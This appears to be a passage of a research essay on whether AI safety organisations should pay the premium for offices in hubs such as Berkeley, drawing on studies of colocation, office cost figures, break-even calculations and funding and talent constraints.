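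Everyone in the Trip.com trial still came in three days a week, so it isn't evidence about a team like Timaeus, which had members on three continents. Performance reviews may also miss a slow loss of training, the harm that Emanuel and colleagues found. They suggest that studies of remote work disagree largely because some measure how much experienced people produce and others measure the quality of beginners' work. If so, their result is compatible with Trip.com's.

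Hybrid work also makes a hub less expensive for a nonprofit. Staff who commute three days a week can live farther out, where rents are lower, and a third fewer resignations would save a small organisation a good deal of recruiting.

### An occasional meeting

Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, tested how meeting at a single evening event affects whether researchers collaborate. Harvard Medical School was offering $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging, and teams could apply only if at least one member had attended one of three evenings in early 2012. The organisers randomly assigned about 400 researchers to rooms of around 30 to 40, where they spent 90 minutes explaining their ideas to one another beside posters.

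Two people from the same room had a 0.28% chance of later applying for a grant together, 75% higher than the 0.16% chance for two people from different rooms. Everyone had received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, and could look up any colleague's publications online, so the extra applications came from having met.

Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, about eight more than would have done so at the rate for different rooms. That difference is small and on the edge of statistical significance, and an application is only the start of a project. Still, all 400 people already worked within the same university and its hospitals, where finding a partner should have been easy. Strangers from different countries might gain more from an evening together, though they would find it harder to follow up.

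Boudreau and colleagues found the strongest effect among people in the same clinical area, while in Catalini's study, neighbouring researchers gained most when their topics differed. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that an evening is long enough for two cancer researchers to spot a joint project, whereas a chemist and a physicist need years of chance conversations first. If so, a conference would be the cheaper way to introduce people within a field, but a shared building would work better for mixing fields.

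### What carries over to safety research

None of these studies measured AI safety researchers, and nobody seems to have published one that did. The offices' own surveys, such as CEEALAR's, rely on residents' guesses. So any conclusion about safety research rests on an analogy with inventors, Parisian scientists or programmers.

The programmers are the group most like safety researchers. They were 29 years old and had been at the firm for 1.4 years on average, much like the staff of a young safety nonprofit, and much of safety research is writing code to run experiments. If the analogy holds, beginners should sit in the same room as the people who review their work at least two days a week. On a fellowship such as MATS, that would mean a desk near the mentor's.

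The best evidence for working side by side supports renting one office and hiring people who will come to it, but that office could be in any city, such as Pittsburgh or Sheffield. The case for Berkeley in particular depends on the evidence about cities, where the gains look smaller. They are perhaps 5% for each doubling of the cluster, and a few per cent in the chance of a breakthrough, if that effect still exists. Whether gains of this size reach the break-even gain depends on what the researcher costs.

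Beginners need to work near experienced people, who mostly live in hubs already. A new nonprofit in Sheffield could seat five beginners together and leave them with nobody to learn from. For beginners, a hub may be worth the rent because they can sit beside experienced colleagues there, even if the city itself adds little.

The evidence on short distances should also lower expectations for offices that are near other organisations but not in the same building. LISA's new building will be within walking distance of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but among the programmers, being a ten-minute walk apart reduced daily feedback as much as being a flight apart. People from the companies may come to LISA's talks, which the Harvard experiment suggests is worthwhile, but they are unlikely to look over a fellow's results every day.

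A single remote member harms a small team more than a large one. In an organisation of five, one person abroad can push every meeting online, and the other four may then talk less among themselves. Safety nonprofits often let one person work remotely, for instance when a good researcher cannot get a visa. Hiring that researcher may well be worthwhile, but the arrangement makes work harder for the whole team. Keeping one daily in-person meeting for those in the office might avoid some of the harm, though nobody in these studies tried it.

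Open publication should reduce the need for hubs. Safety researchers post their results on the same few websites, so two people who study the inside of neural networks probably know each other's work already, like the Parisian laboratories with similar interests. A shared office would be more useful to people who don't read each other's work, such as a mathematician and an adviser on government policy. But open publication can't fully replace contact, because people seldom post failed experiments or their doubts about a popular approach, and at Harvard the booklet of posters did not replace conversation.

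The effect on experienced people deserves more attention than the people who run the offices give it. If senior researchers get less of their own work done when beginners sit nearby, then filling Constellation with fellows slows senior research, and no budget records the loss. The training may still be worth it. The retailer's engineers were more likely to leave for better jobs if they had trained on teams that sat together, so the firm lost part of what it had invested in them. A funder that supports the whole field, such as Coefficient Giving, loses much less, because it still benefits when somebody trains at Redwood and leaves for METR.

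#### Colleagues who use AI agents

All of this evidence is old by AI standards. The data on programmers end in mid-2024, the hybrid trial ran in 2021 and 2022, and the other studies end in 2020 or earlier. None of the studies covers researchers who hand much of their work to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

AI agents could weaken the case for putting a team in one room. Much of what the engineers gained from sitting together was comments on their code, and a beginner in any city can now get detailed comments from a model in seconds. Senior staff might then lose less of their own time when they sit near beginners.

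AI agents could also strengthen the case for being together. When agents write the code and run the experiments, people spend more of their time deciding what to study and whether to believe the results. In Lin and colleagues' data, scientists' involvement fell most in conceiving the research when they worked at a distance. Getting comments from a model also doesn't help researchers meet future employers. Both arguments are guesses until somebody studies people who work this way.

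#### How to find out

Safety organisations could run a better study than any of these at little cost. A shared office could assign desks by lottery, reshuffle them every six months and record who later writes papers together or changes projects. The difficulty is sample size, because an office with 100 members has only 4,950 possible pairs, and Boudreau and colleagues needed more than 26,000 to detect an effect that was barely statistically significant. Collaboration is probably far more common in a small field than among Harvard's doctors, which would make an effect easier to detect, and several offices could pool their results.

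LISA's move to King's Cross is a particularly good opportunity to repeat the Paris study with safety researchers, because LISA will have to decide where every organisation sits. It could assign floors by lottery and publish who worked with whom before and after the move.

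## The costs compared, and how much a hub must add to a researcher's output

No one has run such a lottery yet, but the published costs are good enough to work out how much a hub would have to add to a researcher's output to justify its higher cost.

### What each place costs

| Place | Period | Yearly cost | People counted | Cost per person | What they get | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
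| Lightcone Offices, Berkeley | 2021–23 | $1.4–1.8 million | 100 members | $14,000–18,000 | Desk, food | Donors |
| Constellation, Berkeley | 2023 | $2.8–5.6 million | 100 weekly users | $28,000–56,000 | Desk, meals | Donors; 38% earned |
| FAR Labs, Berkeley | 2024 | $1.14 million | 40–50 members | $22,900–28,600 | Desk, meals, seminars | Donors; at most 38% from dues |
| Mox, San Francisco | Early 2026 | $1.56 million | 50–80 daily users | $19,500–31,200 | Desk, events | Donors; 77% earned |
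| LISA, London | Early budget | $1.22–2.28 million | 120 places | $10,200–19,000 | Desk, meals | Donors and residents' fees |
| CEEALAR, Blackpool | 2026 budget | $355,000–483,000 | 20 residents | $17,750–24,100 | Bedroom, desk, food | Donors and residents' payments |

These costs per person can't be ranked because each office counts people differently. Mox looks cheaper than LISA per desk but more expensive per daily user, though LISA's budget doesn't include an estimate of daily attendance. Constellation's figure is the least reliable because it combines 2023 spending with 2025 attendance.

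The figures also cover different years. When CEEALAR was still called the EA Hotel, it at one point housed, fed and paid a stipend to about 20 people for a total of £6,000 per person a year. Its stated budget for 2026 is more than twice that.

CEEALAR is also the only one of the six whose cost includes a home.

Spending records from the four Bay Area offices suggest that a desk with the usual extras costs very roughly $25,000 a year for someone who uses it regularly.

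### The break-even gain

If a researcher's full cost, including salary, desk and computing, is C dollars a year in a cheaper place, and a hub adds a location premium of P dollars, the break-even gain is P/C. The hub must raise the researcher's output by that fraction for a funder to get the same output per dollar in both places.

If a researcher costs $150,000 a year outside a hub and $65,000 more in one, they have to produce about 43% more in the hub to justify the extra cost. If they also use $200,000 of computing a year, which costs the same everywhere, their total cost outside the hub is $350,000 and they have to produce only about 19% more.

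The lower break-even gain of 19% applies if colleagues talk the researcher out of bad experiments, because the same computing then produces better results. But if the hub makes the researcher work faster, they will run more experiments, so the computing bill will rise with output and the break-even gain will go back up to 43%.

A realistic premium for San Francisco over Pittsburgh is $65,000. Of that, $53,000 is the extra salary needed to offset higher rent. The other $12,000 is the difference between a $25,000 desk in the hub and a desk with lunch in Pittsburgh, which might cost $13,000. The same calculation for Berkeley gives a premium of $31,000 to $42,000.

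#### Three researchers

The Anthropic Fellows Program offers a way to estimate the cost of a beginner. It provides four months of safety research to people with or without previous experience. Anthropic pays each fellow $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing, a combined annual rate of about $380,000.

For a senior experimentalist, FAR.AI's *Senior Research Engineer* gives a salary range of $150,000 to $250,000 for a job that can be done in Berkeley or remotely. The table uses the top of that range and the same computing budget as for the fellow, although a senior researcher may well need more computing.

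The theorist needs only a laptop and earns $120,000, which is the middle of Timaeus's latest salary range and the bottom of FAR.AI's range for research scientists.

| Researcher | Yearly cost in Pittsburgh, with desk | Break-even gain, Berkeley | Break-even gain, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner on Anthropic's terms | $393,000 | 8–11% | 17% |
| Senior experimentalist | $443,000 | 7–9% | 15% |
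| Theorist | $133,000 | 23–32% | 49% |

Benefits and payroll taxes would lower these percentages slightly. Most of the difference between the theorist and the others comes from computing costs. If the experimentalists' extra output came from running more experiments, they would need to produce 12% to 20% more in Berkeley. A theorist who used $50,000 of computing, the most that Thinking Machines gives in credits, would need to produce 17% to 23% more.

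Moretti estimated that inventors' output rises by about 16% when they move to a cluster ten times as large. A gain of that size would justify Berkeley for both experimentalists if they made better use of the same computing, and would roughly cover the extra cost of San Francisco. The theorist would need a cluster about twenty times as large just to reach 23%.

The break-even gain is highest for people who cost very little. A CEEALAR resident without a stipend costs $17,750 a year. A room in Oakland plus a place at the Lightcone Offices would cost nearly $16,000 more, so the resident would have to produce 89% more to justify the move. This treats the resident's time as free. If they had given up a job paying $40,000, counting that salary as a cost would lower the break-even gain to 27%.

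#### What employers pay for location

Employers differ in how much extra they pay in a hub. Coefficient Giving's *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, a job advertisement from 2026, offers 10% less to people outside San Francisco and Washington, so a researcher in either city is paid 11% more. Kairos's top salaries are 38% higher in the Bay Area. *Join our team*, from Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income, offers $120,000 to $145,000 for a job in New York and €75,000 to €90,000 for the same job in Barcelona. At $1.17 to the euro, the New York salary is about 38% higher.

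Anthropic pays its American fellows the same whether they work in Berkeley or at home, so those who move pay the higher rent themselves. It pays fellows in London £2,310 a week, about a fifth less than in the United States. With computing included, a fellow in the United States costs about 12% more than one in London.

### Whether money or people are scarce

The formula assumes that a funder who saves money on one researcher can use it to hire another who is just as good. Suppose a funder has $3 million, and a hub raises output by 30%. At the costs in the first example, the money pays for 20 researchers elsewhere or about 14 in the hub. The 14 would do as much work as about 18 elsewhere, so the funder would get more research from the cheaper place.

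Now suppose the funder can find only ten good researchers. It can afford all ten in either place, and in the hub they do the work of 13. The cheaper place saves $650,000, but that money can't buy any more research this year.

In general, a funder should divide the premium by the value of a year of the researcher's work, which may be far more than it costs. If the funder would pay up to $500,000 for the work of someone who costs $150,000, San Francisco has to increase that researcher's output by only 13%. When good researchers are plentiful, the funder shouldn't value one at more than the cost of hiring another, so the original formula, which divides by cost, applies.

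#### Grants and grantmakers

The field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, currently has more money than its staff can give away. In one job advertisement, it said it expected to spend well over $1 billion in 2026 on AI and other catastrophic risks, and called hiring "the binding constraint" on two teams' plans. Another advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, put its technical safety grants at $40 million in 2024 and over $130 million in 2025. The technical safety team had only three grantmakers.

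In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a member of Coefficient Giving's staff estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year. Without that person, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

A commenter who has made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe and named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could each make good use of another $10 million. The Coefficient Giving employee replied that a good organisation might still lack money because it wanted other donors, its next project fell short of the funder's standard, or nobody had had time to look at it.

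A nonprofit can run short of money even when its main funder has plenty. Mox had only enough cash for a few months when it appealed for donations in 2026. Output per dollar is what matters to an organisation in that position until its grant arrives.

#### Senior researchers and beginners

There is separate evidence of a shortage of researchers, as well as of grantmakers. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said that even organisations with money had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so these organisations mainly hired people who could already work alone.

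AI safety has no shortage of beginners. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of what organisations have published about hiring, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships this year. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The review warns that it relies heavily on MATS, which raises money to train researchers, and Coefficient Giving, which was trying to hire. Both had a reason to emphasise the shortage of talent, but it would be hard to explain why programmes reject so many applicants if beginners were scarce.

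A high rent is therefore easiest to justify for an irreplaceable senior researcher. For beginners, the scarce resource is mentors' time. If sitting together lets each mentor supervise five people instead of four, four mentors can do the work of five, which could easily be worth more than the extra rent. Teichman also found that employers trust direct experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague they know, more than papers or interviews. So beginners have a reason to come to a hub even if it adds nothing to their research.

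#### Whether the money will last

Much more money may be coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Safety would get only part of that. Anthropic has since gone public. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the centre of philanthropy to move to Silicon Valley. If it does, being near funders would be a stronger reason to live in the Bay Area.

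But this money depends on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen of Manifund reports asking about five people how likely those companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model, Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, and Jaan Tallinn are also heavily invested in AI.

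A crash would probably bring down San Francisco's rents too, since the AI boom helped push them up. That would help an organisation that rents month to month, but one with a five-year office lease would still owe the old rent and have less money to pay it.

### Part of the time in a hub

Spending a few months in a hub costs much less than moving there. Four months in Berkeley add $10,000 to $14,000 to the cost of a theorist, a third of the yearly premium, and keeping an empty flat in Pittsburgh adds $5,400. If the theorist then works from Pittsburgh for two years, the stay adds 5% or 6% to the normal cost of the whole period, before flights. It pays for itself if it raises their average output over that period by the same percentage. Living in Berkeley throughout would require a gain of 23% to 32%.

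The comparison depends on the average gain in output over time, so a large gain that fades after a year might not be enough. However, the study of the Paris laboratories suggests that some of the gain would last.

Regular visits are another option. Four week-long trips a year, at a guessed $3,000 each, would cost $12,000, which is 9% of the theorist's cost and 3% of the senior experimentalist's. The eight days of travel would also take up about 3% of the working year. Visitors may not need to pay for a desk. The head of Metaculus, a forecasting company, says its staff come to San Francisco a couple of times a month and work at Mox instead of renting desks.

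Remote work can also mean late hours, which budgets don't show. FAR.AI requires remote staff to overlap with the Berkeley working day for two hours, so someone in Warsaw has to work until about eight in the evening.

Splitting a team also saves money, but it is the least attractive compromise because the team loses the feedback that comes from sharing a room. If a team of five has two people in Berkeley and three in Pittsburgh, the two in Berkeley cost an extra $62,000 to $84,000, and bringing the others there twice a year costs about $18,000. Together, that is about half the extra $155,000 to $210,000 it would cost to base all five in Berkeley.

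A split makes more sense when the people in the hub do a different job from everyone else. A director could live in Berkeley to meet funders while the researchers worked together in Pittsburgh, so the organisation would pay the hub premium for only one person. But the director would know less about how the research was going, and the researchers would meet few people from other organisations.

### What the formula leaves out

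The formula needs a measure of output, and safety research doesn't have a good one. Counting papers would give a routine evaluation the same weight as a discovery that changes what everyone else works on. If most of the value comes from a few discoveries, a hub that produced one extra discovery in ten years could be worth the rent even if it made no visible difference in the other nine years.

Staff turnover can raise the premium. Suppose replacing the theorist costs $60,000 in recruitment and lost work, and being near the AI companies raises the theorist's chance of leaving in a given year by ten percentage points. That adds $6,000 a year to the premium and about five percentage points to the break-even gain. The $60,000 and the ten points are both guesses. A hub can also save money on turnover, because a nonprofit in Berkeley may find a replacement sooner than one in Pittsburgh.

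Families pay much more. A two-bedroom flat in San Francisco costs an extra $46,700 a year, which takes about $78,000 in salary before tax to cover. Adding the more expensive desk, the theorist would have to produce about two-thirds more to break even. This estimate leaves out childcare and the career of the theorist's partner, who might earn far more in San Francisco or might have to give up a good job to move there.

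The formula also leaves out a researcher's effect on colleagues' output. A senior researcher might produce no more in Berkeley than in Pittsburgh but raise the output of five equally productive colleagues by 2% each. Those gains add up to 10% of one researcher's output, enough to cover the senior experimentalist's premium in Berkeley. The employer pays the whole premium, but most of the benefit may go to other organisations, so a funder that supports all of them has more reason than the employer to pay for the move.

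Such a funder also has to consider how the move affects the place the researcher leaves. If a senior mathematician moves from Melbourne to Berkeley, students in Melbourne lose a mentor and may have nobody else to ask for advice.
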